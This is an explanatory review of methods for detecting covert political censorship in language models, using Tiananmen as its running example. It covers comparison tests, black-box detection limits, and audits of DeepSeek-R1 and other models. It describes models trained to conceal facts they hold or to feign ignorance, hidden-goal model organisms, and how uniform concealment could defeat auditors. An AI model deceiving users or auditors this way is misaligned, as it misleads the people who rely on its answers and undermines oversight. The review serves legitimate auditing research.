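# Detecting Censorship in Language Models Trained to Conceal in Every Language and Phrasing

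## What censorship in a language model looks like, and what an auditor must tell apart

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to users. Many people now ask these models factual questions, including ones about politics and history. Covert censorship here means withholding or distorting a fact on political grounds without telling the user. Researchers have studied it most closely in models from China, though Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports findings that state-controlled media and restrictive speech laws affect American models too.

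China's rules explain part of that attention. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the Interim Measures of 2023, which oblige generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Measures prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and providers whose services can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Companies do the restricting, and a state regulator audits them.

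One question will serve as the example from here on: "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" The central fact is not in doubt. The Chinese government sent military forces against civilian protesters, a statement that *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) includes in a set of facts checked against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources. A model that does not give this fact to the user can reply in four ways (the wordings are invented for illustration):

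1. It refuses. "Sorry, I can't discuss that."
2. It claims not to know. "I have no record of any notable event in the square that year."
3. It gives the official account. "The authorities dealt with a disturbance in accordance with the law and restored stability."
4. It answers fluently and leaves the fact out, with two paragraphs on the size of the square, its monuments and its state ceremonies, and not a word about protesters or soldiers.

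All four types have counterparts in the answers of real models. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that when a user asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it skipped the reasoning and apologised that it could not answer. The paper also reports that the same model recited Beijing's position when asked about Taiwan's independence movement. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, it replied that there was "no official information in China" identifying him as one, which is close to claiming not to know. When they asked about internet censorship, one answer never mentioned the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and focused instead on lawful management of the internet. This last answer both omits the fact and gives the official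 account, so the four types can overlap.

### Hard and soft censorship

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, sort such replies into hard and soft censorship. Hard censorship is an explicit refusal or a placeholder instead of an answer. Soft censorship is an answer that omits or plays down notable elements. In the Tiananmen example, the refusal is hard censorship. The claim not to know is also hard under their scheme, since one of their sample refusals is a model saying it has no access to data on people. The fluent omission is soft, and so is the official account, since *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) classes historical revisionism and selective framing as soft censorship. That study leaves both out because they do not show up as refusals.

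Refusals are easier to count than other forms of censorship, so any figure based on them alone calls for caution. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared English and Chinese requests and found that models which refuse outright in English tend to deflect in Chinese, either by sending the user to official channels or by hedging until the answer contains little information. A count of explicit refusals would miss most of these deflections. For the same reason, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, stopped matching stock phrases and had a second language model judge each answer. Their rubric counted state-aligned narratives, deflection and omission as forms of refusal.

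Soft censorship is harder to measure because someone has to decide what a full answer would have contained. Noels and colleagues asked many models to describe the same political figures and used agreement among them as the standard. For example, if enough models mention that a person is accused of a war crime, a model that leaves the accusation out counts as censoring it. The method scales well, but it misses any omission that most models share.

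Keyword counts have a different problem in that they don't distinguish an honest "I do not know" from a feigned one. Pan and Xu detected refusals in Chinese by searching short replies for set phrases, including the Chinese for "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know". This method agreed with human and model judgments over 90% of the time, which is accurate enough for their purpose of comparing refusal rates between groups of models.

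A refusal alerts the user that something is missing, even if the stated reason hides the political one, as when DeepSeek-R1 described itself as an assistant that gives "helpful and harmless" responses. The other three replies give no such warning. A reader who has never heard of the 1989 protests would believe, after reading the fluent answer, that the question had been addressed.

### Where the censorship sits

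When a chat service blocks an answer, the model may not be responsible. Providers often place a filter around the model, a separate program that inspects what goes in and what comes out. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, examined these filters in March 2025 by intercepting and decrypting the traffic between a browser and five Chinese services. They sent 80 sensitive questions in English and in both Chinese scripts, five times each. Four of the services (Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi) blocked the Tiananmen question in Chinese at the input stage, before any search began or the model produced any text.

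Other blocks came after the model had answered. When a user asked in English "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's server sent the browser a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but a filter replaced it on the screen with a content warning. An auditor who looked only at the screen would wrongly conclude that the model had withheld the answer.

Surface clues can help an auditor tell whether a response came from a filter or the model itself. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages, and refusals that recur word for word across unrelated questions, to outside guardrails. They attribute refusals that vary in wording to the model's own training. These clues are not always reliable. DeepSeek's input block appeared on screen with no warning, and Ablove and colleagues needed the network traffic to distinguish it from an ordinary refusal by the model.

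Censorship can also sit in the weights, the millions or billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. After training a model on a huge general corpus, developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples, which can teach it to refuse or recast whole topics. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, suggests that providers keep a bank of questions known to provoke risky output, optimise the model against it, and fine-tune on annotated safety data. It also tells them to refuse questions that plainly invite "illegal and unhealthy information" and to answer all others. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, gets any censorship trained into the weights but not the provider's filter.

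The third place is the training data. If the corpus contains no accounts of 1989, the model has no knowledge of those events to withhold. The same standard requires providers to filter all training data before use and to reject any source in which sampling finds more than 5 percent illegal and unhealthy content. Gaps can also arise without any act by the developer. Pan and Xu point out that decades of online censorship have left little material on protests and other collective action in Chinese digital text, so models trained on that text learn little about these subjects.

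State media text that fills the gap can also shape a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for text that overlaps heavily with news scripted or curated by the state. They found over 3.1 million such documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then trained Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its original training, further on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model agreed that China is an autocracy, but a version with more of this training denied it and spoke of "people's democracy". Nobody had trained these models to hide anything; they gave the official account because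 it was in their training data.

A test of the model itself can detect censorship in the weights. It cannot show how the model would answer a question that a filter intercepted, unless the auditor bypasses the filter, for instance by running the published weights on another machine. Where the training data lacked a fact, a test may show that the model cannot supply it, but the reason lies in the corpus and in the decisions of the people who assembled it. Noels and colleagues concede that intent is often impossible to assess from outside, so they use the word "censorship" loosely.

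### Hidden, removed or never learned

An auditor must tell apart concealment, erasure and ignorance. A model conceals a fact if it holds the fact but does not state it when a user asks. A fact is erased if it was in the model and someone has removed it, so that no prompt brings it out. A model is ignorant of a fact if it never learned it. Erasure is the goal of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose one chosen piece of knowledge and keep the rest. Unlearning that only stops the model from mentioning the fact produces concealment.

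Three models could give the same answer when asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989: "I have no record of any notable event in the square that year." The first learned about the killings from its training text and was later fine-tuned to deny them. The second also learned about them, but its developer then erased the knowledge. The third was trained on a corpus from which censors had already removed any mention of them. The answer is false for the first model, which is concealing what it learned, but accurate for the other two, which no longer have the knowledge or never had it.

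The official account and the fluent omission are just as ambiguous, since a model that was never trained on the fact will leave it out and may repeat whatever version was in its training data. A refusal doesn't show that the model learned the fact either, because fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse every question that mentions Tiananmen Square, whether or not it learned anything about 1989.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a real case of this kind, with a hidden goal in place of a political fact. Two models denied having the same goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, but nothing in their visible answers showed which was which. Censorship researchers meet the same problem in existing models. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, it described him as a Japanese scientist known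 for work on nuclear weapons technology. They treat completely inaccurate answers as a signal of censorship, which is reasonable when such answers cluster on sensitive topics in Chinese models. But they accept that any single answer could result from filtering or from a model with sparse knowledge making something up.

Comparing a model's answers can show whether it is concealing a fact or never learned it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight Chinese models sensitive questions, including some about the Tiananmen protests. The models often refused, deflected or asserted falsehoods, but occasionally they answered correctly. A model that had never learned the facts could hardly produce them, so the false answers pointed to concealment. In a comparison test, an auditor applies this inference deliberately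 by prompting the model in two contexts where the same fact matters, such as two languages or two wordings, and looking for one in which the model reveals it.

The methods an auditor can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, as any customer does. With white-box access, the auditor can also read or change the model's weights and its internal states, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. One tool for reading those states is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect particular information in them, such as whether the statement the model is making is true.

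Testing such a method requires cases where the right answer is already known. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues warn that these can be poor substitutes for real cases, because an implanted behaviour may be narrow and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method. The censored Chinese models they study avoid this problem. However, those models sometimes reveal the information they usually withhold, which is how researchers know they have it.

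A developer who wanted to defeat the comparison would train the model to stop leaking the fact. The model would then deny the events of 1989 on every attempt, in English and in Chinese, whether asked bluntly or through a harmless-looking history exercise. This is uniform concealment, which holds in every language, wording and task an auditor can try. Comparing the answers would reveal no contradiction, just as with a model that had lost the fact or never had it, so the auditor would need other evidence to tell these cases apart.

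## How a comparison reveals concealment, and why uniform answers defeat it

Suppose an auditor runs a comparison test by asking a model about the killings of 1989 in two contexts, A and B.

1. In context A, the model states that soldiers fired on protesters. Nothing in the prompt supplied this detail, and a guess is unlikely to have produced it, so the model holds the fact.
2. In context B, the auditor asks for the same fact and the model leaves it out.
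3. Both answers come from one model, so the model also held the fact when it gave the second answer. Something about context B keeps the fact out of the reply.

The argument needs only black-box access, because the answer in context A shows what the model holds.

The comparison gives much stronger evidence that the model holds the fact than that politics explains the omission. One detailed, accurate account is enough to show that the model holds the fact. But two contexts always differ in more than their political sensitivity, and any of the other differences might explain the omission. The auditor has to rule out these innocent explanations, and which ones matter depends on what the auditor varies between the two contexts.

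### Changing the language, the wording or the task

In a cross-lingual comparison, a tester asks a model the same question in two languages, say English and Chinese. If a fact appears only in the English answers, the model may just be worse at Chinese, or the translation may be clumsy or slightly change the question's meaning. A control question helps check whether weak Chinese is the cause. In May 1980, South Korean soldiers killed protesters in the city of Gwangju, an event that a Chinese censor has less reason to hide. If the model describes Gwangju well in both languages but describes Tiananmen only in English, weak Chinese is a poor explanation for the gap.

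An auditor can avoid most translation problems by comparing two scripts of one language. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt wrote each prompt in Simplified characters, the main script of mainland China, and in Traditional characters, the main script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The grammar and word meanings stay the same, and only the character codes in the input differ.

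A harder explanation to rule out is that the model learned the fact only from text in one language and fails to retrieve it in the other, although nobody trained it to withhold anything. The Gwangju control doesn't help rule this out, because censors removed Tiananmen from much of the Chinese text that models learn from and had less reason to remove Gwangju. The politically sensitive facts are therefore also the ones that Chinese text covers badly.

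Ahmed and colleagues show that this problem occurs in practice. They tested popular models such as ChatGPT, which is not available in mainland China and has no obvious reason to follow Beijing's rules. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, its answer in Traditional Chinese described concentration camps and forced assimilation, while its answer in Simplified Chinese mentioned only "some tense relations" with the Han majority. They found evidence of such bias in every model they evaluated and attribute it to training text that had already passed through state censorship. An auditor who treated every difference between languages as proof of deliberate training would accuse the developers of all these models.

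Ahmed and colleagues also wrote prompts in English and told the model to reply in one of the two scripts. This separates the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reply's language. Suppose a model omits a fact when prompted in Chinese but states it in Simplified Chinese when prompted in English. The model can express the fact in that script, so the auditor can look for the cause of the omission in the Chinese prompt. That cause could still be poor retrieval.

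A reframing comparison keeps the language and changes the wording, the stated purpose or the visible political content. An auditor might ask "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and then request a day-by-day timeline of Beijing in early June 1989 for a history class. If the answers differ, the main innocent explanation is that the two requests differ in meaning. A timeline that skips the night of the shooting has an obvious gap, while the direct question leaves the model freer to choose what to mention. To check this explanation, the auditor can make the same pair of requests about Gwangju. If the change of wording makes no difference there, it is less likely to explain the difference for Tiananmen.

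*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* uses a language model to extract the topics from politically sensitive prompts, then inserts those topics into the template "Can you answer questions about ...?" This hides the political intent, but it also changes a request for information into a question about the model's abilities. A model that refuses the original prompt and answers "yes" to the template hasn't stated any fact about the topic, so the comparison shows what triggers a refusal but not whether the model knows anything about the topic.

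The template also caused Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to give irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 87% of the masked prompts. The paper excludes such replies from its refusal rates, so the 27% it reports for this model on masked prompts is based on about an eighth of the replies. The paper is also inconsistent about which result would indicate censorship. Its introduction treats a fall in refusals after masking as a sign of censorship, which is what a comparison test looks for, but its measurements count the refusals that remain after masking.

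The researchers tried a second method that leaves the prompt's wording, and so its meaning, unchanged. They edited Llama 3.1 8B's internal states to remove the information that marks a prompt as political, and the model's refusals of the original prompts fell from 63% to 15%. This method requires white-box access, and it still measures how often the model refuses rather than how many facts it gives.

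In a neutral-task comparison, the auditor sets a task that requires the fact without asking for it directly. For example, the auditor might invent an undated diary entry in which a Beijing student sees soldiers enter the square at night, and ask the model to date it. A model that answers "June 1989", but tells a user who asks directly that it has no record of any event, appears to be using knowledge it denies. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to behave this way. One wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

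An auditor needs to rule out task difficulty as the cause of the gap. Recognising a fact is often easier than recalling it, so a model that conceals nothing might date the diary correctly and still fail an open question about 1989. It might also date the diary without knowing the fact, since the diary mentions soldiers and a square. The auditor can set the same two tasks about a similarly obscure, nonpolitical event and see whether the gap persists.

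Guessing is easier to control when the task offers fixed options. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counted a question as known only if the model chose the right option in every rotation of the answer order. With four options, a model that guessed independently each time would pass this check on about one question in 256.

### An example with two languages

In an example with invented numbers, an auditor asks a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, each time in a new conversation. A grader marks whether each answer says that soldiers used force against protesters. The model says so in 61 of the English answers and 8 of the Chinese ones.

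To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can calculate a *z* score, which measures the gap in units of the variation that chance alone would produce:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of answers that state the fact in each language (0.61 and 0.08), *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answers (100 each), and *p* is the share across both languages (69 of 200, or 0.345). The difference is 0.53 and the denominator is about 0.067, so *z* is about 7.9. If the true rates were equal, about 5% of audits would give a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction, and almost none would give one as large as 7.9.

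Suppose the auditor also asks about Gwangju and counts 58 correct answers in English and 52 in Chinese, which gives a *z* of about 0.9. The model's Chinese seems good enough for this kind of question. Chance and weak Chinese are now poor explanations for the Tiananmen gap, which leaves concealment or missing information in the Chinese training text.

The developer then trains the model to withhold the fact in every language. When the auditor repeats the test, the counts are 8 in English and 7 in Chinese, and *z* is about 0.3. A model that never learned about 1989 could give the same counts by sometimes guessing correctly, because a question about a famous square in a particular year suggests protests and soldiers. The comparison therefore can't distinguish that model from the one that withholds the fact.

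This example works only because the remaining correct answers look like guesses. If the eight English answers gave accurate dates, names and places, they alone would show that the model knows the fact. Casademunt and colleagues reasoned this way when they took occasional correct answers as evidence of suppressed knowledge. A model that stated the fact in 30 answers out of 100 in both languages would also produce a *z* of zero, but its answers would show that it knows the fact. To defeat the auditor, the training has to make the languages agree and also push the rate of correct answers down to what a model that doesn't know the fact would reach by guessing.

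A small *z* doesn't prove that the two rates are equal either. With counts of 8 and 7, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −6 to +8 percentage points. The training may have left a real gap that 100 answers per language are too few to reveal, and an auditor who collected more might find it.

### The limit on any black-box test

Trying more languages, stranger wordings or a long chain of follow-up questions may help an auditor detect concealment, depending on how closely the concealing model's answers match those of a model that lacks the information.

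A model's output distribution for a prompt is the list of all possible answers with the probability of each. Suppose the concealing model and the ignorant model have the same output distribution for every prompt, where a prompt includes any earlier conversation. Then every transcript the auditor could collect has the same probability under both models. An auditor who starts out thinking the two are equally likely has no reason to change that view after reading any transcript, and can do no better than toss a coin. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a result of this kind for models that misbehave only on rare inputs. As long as none of the auditor's questions is such an input, the odds stay even, including when the auditor chooses each question based on the previous answers.

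Real training won't produce an exact match, so we also need to consider close matches. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance. Each model has some probability of giving an answer from a particular set, such as all answers that mention soldiers. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any such set. It is 0 if the models' answer distributions are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. If the concealing model mentions soldiers in 10% of its answers and the ignorant model in 8%, the distance for that prompt is at least 0.02.

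Let *e* be the largest total variation distance between the two models on any prompt, and let *q* be the number of questions the auditor asks. If the two models are equally likely at the start, then

probability of a correct guess ≤ (1 + *qe*)/2

The bound combines two standard results. The first applies when someone sees a single sample and must say which of two equally likely distributions it came from. Srivastava shows that the best possible method is right with probability (1 + *D*)/2, where *D* is the total variation distance between the distributions. In an audit, the sample is the whole transcript.

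The other result is that *D* is at most *qe*. For a fixed list of questions, this follows because the distance between two sets of independent draws is at most the sum of the distances between the individual draws. Proving this inequality is an exercise in the Cambridge course sheet *Mixing Times of Markov Chains* (2025).

An auditor who adapts the questions does no better. Suppose the same auditor questions both models side by side. We can pair up the models' random choices so that their answers to any one prompt agree with probability at least 1 − *e*. As long as all the answers agree, the auditor sees the same transcript from both models and asks both the same next question. Each question therefore adds at most *e* to the chance that the transcripts differ. After *q* questions that chance is at most *qe*, so the distance between the transcripts is also at most *qe*.

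To be right 90% of the time, the auditor needs (1 + *qe*)/2 to be at least 0.9, so *q* must be at least 0.8/*e*. If the models differ by at most 0.01 on any prompt, the auditor needs at least 80 questions. The pairing argument raises this minimum to about 160, because the chance that all *q* answers agree is at least (1 − *e*)^*q*.

These are minimum numbers, and whether they are enough depends on how the models differ. Suppose the concealing model gives a full and unmistakable account of the killings in 1% of its answers and otherwise behaves exactly like the ignorant model. About 160 questions are then enough, because the auditor needs to see only one such account. But if the only difference is that one model mentions soldiers in 8% of its answers and the other in 7%, each answer is very weak evidence. The auditor would need about 4,600 answers to be right 90% of the time, even knowing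 both rates in advance.

A leak may also depend on the prompt. Srivastava works through a case in which one prompt in a thousand triggers the revealing behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know which prompts are likely to work, and so draws them at random, needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. On a real model, an auditor who knows which wordings tend to make a model answer more freely can need far fewer, though the bound on *q* still applies.

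Researchers who have two models can estimate the distance between them, and better access greatly reduces the number of queries they need. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives bounds on this number. With samples alone, it grows in proportion to *n*²*K*/*d*², where *n* is the length of the text in tokens (words or pieces of words), *K* is the number of tokens that could come next, and *d* is the desired precision. If researchers can read the model's noise-free probabilities for the next token, it grows in proportion to *n*/*d*². For 100 tokens, 20 candidates for each and a precision of 0.1, these formulas give 20 million and 10,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

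An auditor of a censored model rarely has the second model, because nobody publishes a copy of a commercial model that is identical except that it never learned about 1989. The bound on *q* assumes that the auditor knows exactly how both models answer. A real auditor has to guess how an ignorant version would answer, and so is in a worse position than the formula suggests.

### Consistent answers can still be overt or wrong

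The developer has a similar problem. The argument for indistinguishability assumes a perfect imitation of ignorance, which requires knowing how an ignorant model would answer. Besides omitting a statement about the killings, the model has to be suitably vague about the Goddess of Democracy, the statue that students put up in the square, and about the photograph of a man facing a column of tanks. Otherwise it would describe the aftermath and symbols of an event while denying any knowledge of the event itself. One way to learn how an ignorant model would answer is to train one on filtered data, but the developer could then release that model and would have nothing to conceal.

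Training for uniform answers is a much easier goal, and the answers don't have to resemble ignorance. A model can be fully consistent, in that its answers agree with each other, without being covert, because users may still be able to tell that it is withholding something.

The simplest case is a uniform refusal. A model that replies "Sorry, I can't discuss that" in every language, to every wording and in every task passes all three comparisons, because no context brings out the fact. But the refusal is overt, and an auditor who sees the model decline to discuss Tiananmen but not Gwangju has good evidence of a political rule. A refusal doesn't show whether the model holds the fact, though. Casademunt and colleagues were interested in hidden knowledge, so they built their question set to favor questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over questions the model always refused.

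A uniform official account is harder for the user to notice. If the model always replies that the authorities restored stability and nobody died, its answers agree with each other and don't hint at a refusal. Anyone with a reliable outside source can show that the answers are false. This establishes distortion but not concealment, because a model can pick up the official account from state media in its training data, as Waight and colleagues showed. The distinction may not matter much to a user deciding whether to trust the answer, but it does matter to an auditor who wants to know whether the developer trained the model to hide something.

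The reply "I have no record of any notable event in the square that year" is harder to catch. The claim is about the model's own knowledge, so no one can refute it with a history book. This reply comes closest to the perfect imitation the bound assumes, provided the model is consistent across all the related facts.

There is some evidence on how close existing models come to that. Dingeto compared wrong answers a model gave to hide what it knew with wrong answers it gave because it didn't know. He tested detectors that used only black-box cues on three models modified to hide their abilities or lose access to them. The detectors' AUC, the chance of ranking a random concealed case above a random unknown one, was 0.645, 0.845 and 0.860, where 0.5 equals guessing. The models' behaviour therefore still differed somewhat between the two cases. However, nobody had trained these models to imitate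 ignorance in every language and wording, and a developer who did might push the scores closer to 0.5.

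## What comparison tests find in today's censored models

The censored models that researchers have audited so far are far from consistent in what they conceal. They refuse a question in one language and answer it in another, or omit from an answer information they had just written in their reasoning. The causes of these gaps are less clear, because most of the audits count refusals and few check whether a model states a particular fact. The models in the audits below date from 2024 and 2025.

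### Languages and scripts

Noels and colleagues made the widest cross-lingual comparison. They sent the request "Tell me about [name]" for 2,371 political figures to 14 models built in the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. Each model received the request in each of the six official UN languages it supports. Another language model compared the 156,486 answers with the figures' Wikipedia pages and marked 3.3% as refusals and 8.8% as descriptions that didn't match the person.

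Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. Some of their refusals recurred word for word, which suggests a filter. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen also refused more about people born in their own country, but they refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese. Mistral, a French model, also refused most in Arabic, and its maker has no obvious reason to censor Arabic readers, so the models' weaker Arabic is a more likely cause than a censorship policy.

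Baidu's model Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but often left things out, so counting only refusals would have missed the omissions. But the evidence on omissions is thin. Noels and colleagues counted a missing detail as an omission only if 80% of the models mentioned it. For accusations of crimes, only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures met that threshold, so a single figure changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. Wenxiaoyan also writes shorter answers than most models, and the analysis doesn't control for length.

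The study also doesn't separate concealment from ignorance. Some of the answers it counts as refusals are statements that the model doesn't know the person, which may be true. It also excludes wrong descriptions, so it would not count an answer like the one that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

Ahmed and colleagues compared seven Western models' responses to prompts in simplified and traditional Chinese. The prompts covered 1,147 sensitive subjects, including keywords blocked on the Chinese internet and the names of political prisoners. As a control, they added 491 random nouns with no political meaning. They sent each prompt to each model ten times.

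To judge so many answers, they trained a classifier to tell text that has passed through Chinese censorship from text that hasn't, using articles from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that must follow China's censorship rules, and Chinese Wikipedia, which the Great Firewall blocks. It classified 91% of news articles correctly, including 93% of those from Chinese state media and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The classifier measures how much an answer resembles censored text, which may be a matter of tone alone. It doesn't check whether facts are missing.

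With Chinese prompts, the classifier labelled significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers as censored for four of the seven models: GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 showed the same difference with the random nouns, so politics is a poor explanation for its result. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled almost no Simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of Traditional ones.

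Contrary to the simple expectation, the models also refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850). Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of that gap, and without it the totals are 5,443 and 5,185. Ahmed and colleagues treated a significant difference in refusals in either direction as possible evidence of bias. This makes a model more likely to count as biased, so their finding of bias in every model is weaker than it sounds. Still, 32 of their 56 tests gave a significant result, while chance alone would produce about three, so these models do answer differently in the two scripts.

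*R1dacted* compares how often DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, censors the same questions in different languages. The researchers collected questions on sensitive topics from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and discarded any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. They kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, usually by giving a stock official answer. When they translated these questions, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi.

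The English rate is 100% because a question entered the set only if R1 censored it. A second run in English would probably give a somewhat lower figure, so the tiny gap between English and Chinese isn't evidence of a real difference. The Farsi gap is harder to dismiss, because repeating the original questions in English would be unlikely to bring the rate near 61%. When the team wrote 2,880 new English questions, 30 for each of 96 topics, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions in 86 of the topics.

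R1 gave uncensored replies in Farsi to about 3,900 questions that it censored in English. An auditor could start a comparison test from these replies, but "uncensored" here means only that R1 neither refused nor gave a stock answer. The auditor would still have to check whether the Farsi replies contain the facts missing from the English ones.

### Equal totals can hide differences

A model can refuse at similar rates in two languages and still treat them differently. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeats the same audit every two weeks. It sends each model 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, in English and in Chinese translation, and asks the model to repeat the text. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the pages in English and 2.7% in Chinese, or about 78 and 84 pages. An auditor would attribute that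 difference to chance, since its *z* score is about 0.5.

The rates also nearly matched on 20 topics that censors suppress on the Chinese internet, at 31.36% in English and 30.51% in Chinese. But DeepSeek most often refused prompts about freedom of speech and liberalism in China when asked in English, and about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule when asked in Chinese. Outside these 20 topics, English refusals clustered in news media and Covid-19, and Chinese refusals in political systems and protest.

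Overall refusal rates can't show whether a model refuses the same pages in English and Chinese. If it refuses 80 pages in each language, the rates are equal whether the two lists contain the same 80 pages or 160 different ones. An auditor should therefore compare the answers page by page, and count the pages the model refused only in English and those it refused only in Chinese, because the block failed on each of these pages in the other language.

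The task limits what such a page can reveal about the model. The prompt contains the text, so a model can repeat a page on the 1989 protests without having learned anything about them. Many of DeepSeek's refusals were error codes from the service, so the differences between the two languages may come from a filter like those Ablove and colleagues found in Chinese chat services, and may not exist in the published weights. DeepSeek's refusals were very stable, as expected from a fixed filter. Over successive rounds, it switched between refusing and repeating on only 7 pages in English and 3 in Chinese, compared with 173 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

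The same monitoring shows that an audit can go out of date within two weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no announcement from OpenAI. An auditor who tested one language before that change and another after it would have found a large difference caused by the timing of the tests rather than by language.

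Single requests are unreliable too. GPT-4.1 never refused a page on anti-abortion movements during the regular rounds, but refused it 75 times when Dai and colleagues sent it another 100 times.

### Removing the visible politics

The reframing comparison in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* covers seven models and 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half of the prompts are based on tweets censored in five countries. The other half are questions that are sensitive in China, adapted to the politics of several countries, including the United States and France. Complete refusals fell for every model when the masked prompts asked only whether the model could discuss the topic.

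| Model | Refused original prompts | Refused masked prompts | Share of refusals that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% (from 13% of replies) | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Llama 70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |

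These figures don't separate Chinese models from the rest. The American model Llama 3.3 70B looks the most censored of the seven, and DeepSeek the least, when they are ranked by how much masking reduces refusals. The two swap places when the models are ranked by the refusals that remain after masking, leaving aside Llama 3.1 8B, which gave mostly useless replies to the masked prompts.

The masking comparison also has no control like the Gwangju one. A request for instructions to commit a non-political crime might also go from a refusal to a "yes" when reworded as a question about what the model can discuss, in which case the fall in refusals would have little to do with politics. The size of the fall also depends on what counts as a refusal. Llama 3.3 70B's complete refusals almost vanished, but its partial refusals, in which it hedges and gives some of the answer, rose from 9% to 20%.

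The DeepSeek model in the table is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. *R1dacted* put its 10,030 questions to the same distilled model, which censored only 0.15% of them, so the model's results are a poor guide to R1 itself.

### Reasoning against answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, testers can compare that reasoning with the answer in the same reply. If the reasoning mentions the 1989 shootings and the answer doesn't, poor translation and weak Chinese can't explain the omission. The main innocent explanation is that answers are usually shorter than the reasoning and so leave out details.

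Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, applied this comparison to DeepSeek-R1. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one. They also asked about 20 neutral topics unconnected with China, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021. For each reply they calculated

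relevance score = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

Of the 646 sensitive topics, 12 (1.9%) produced an error or an empty reply. Another 72 scored zero, meaning the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's words and the answer contained none. The paper gives the 72 as 11.1% of the non-empty replies, but that is their share of all 646 topics. None of the neutral topics scored zero.

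Suppose the topic is "1989 Tiananmen protests" and the reasoning uses all three words. An answer with two paragraphs on the square's size and monuments still contains "Tiananmen", so it scores 33 and doesn't count as suppression. The measure therefore misses omissions in fluent answers. Conversely, an answer that describes the protests in different words could score zero even though it suppresses nothing.

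The neutral group is too small to be strong evidence by itself. If 11% of neutral topics also scored zero, a sample of 20 would contain no such topic about one time in ten. The neutral topics had higher median scores, which supports the same conclusion. But they are mostly famous events and broad themes, while many of the sensitive topics are labels for particular Chinese news stories. Those may be harder for R1 to discuss for reasons other than politics.

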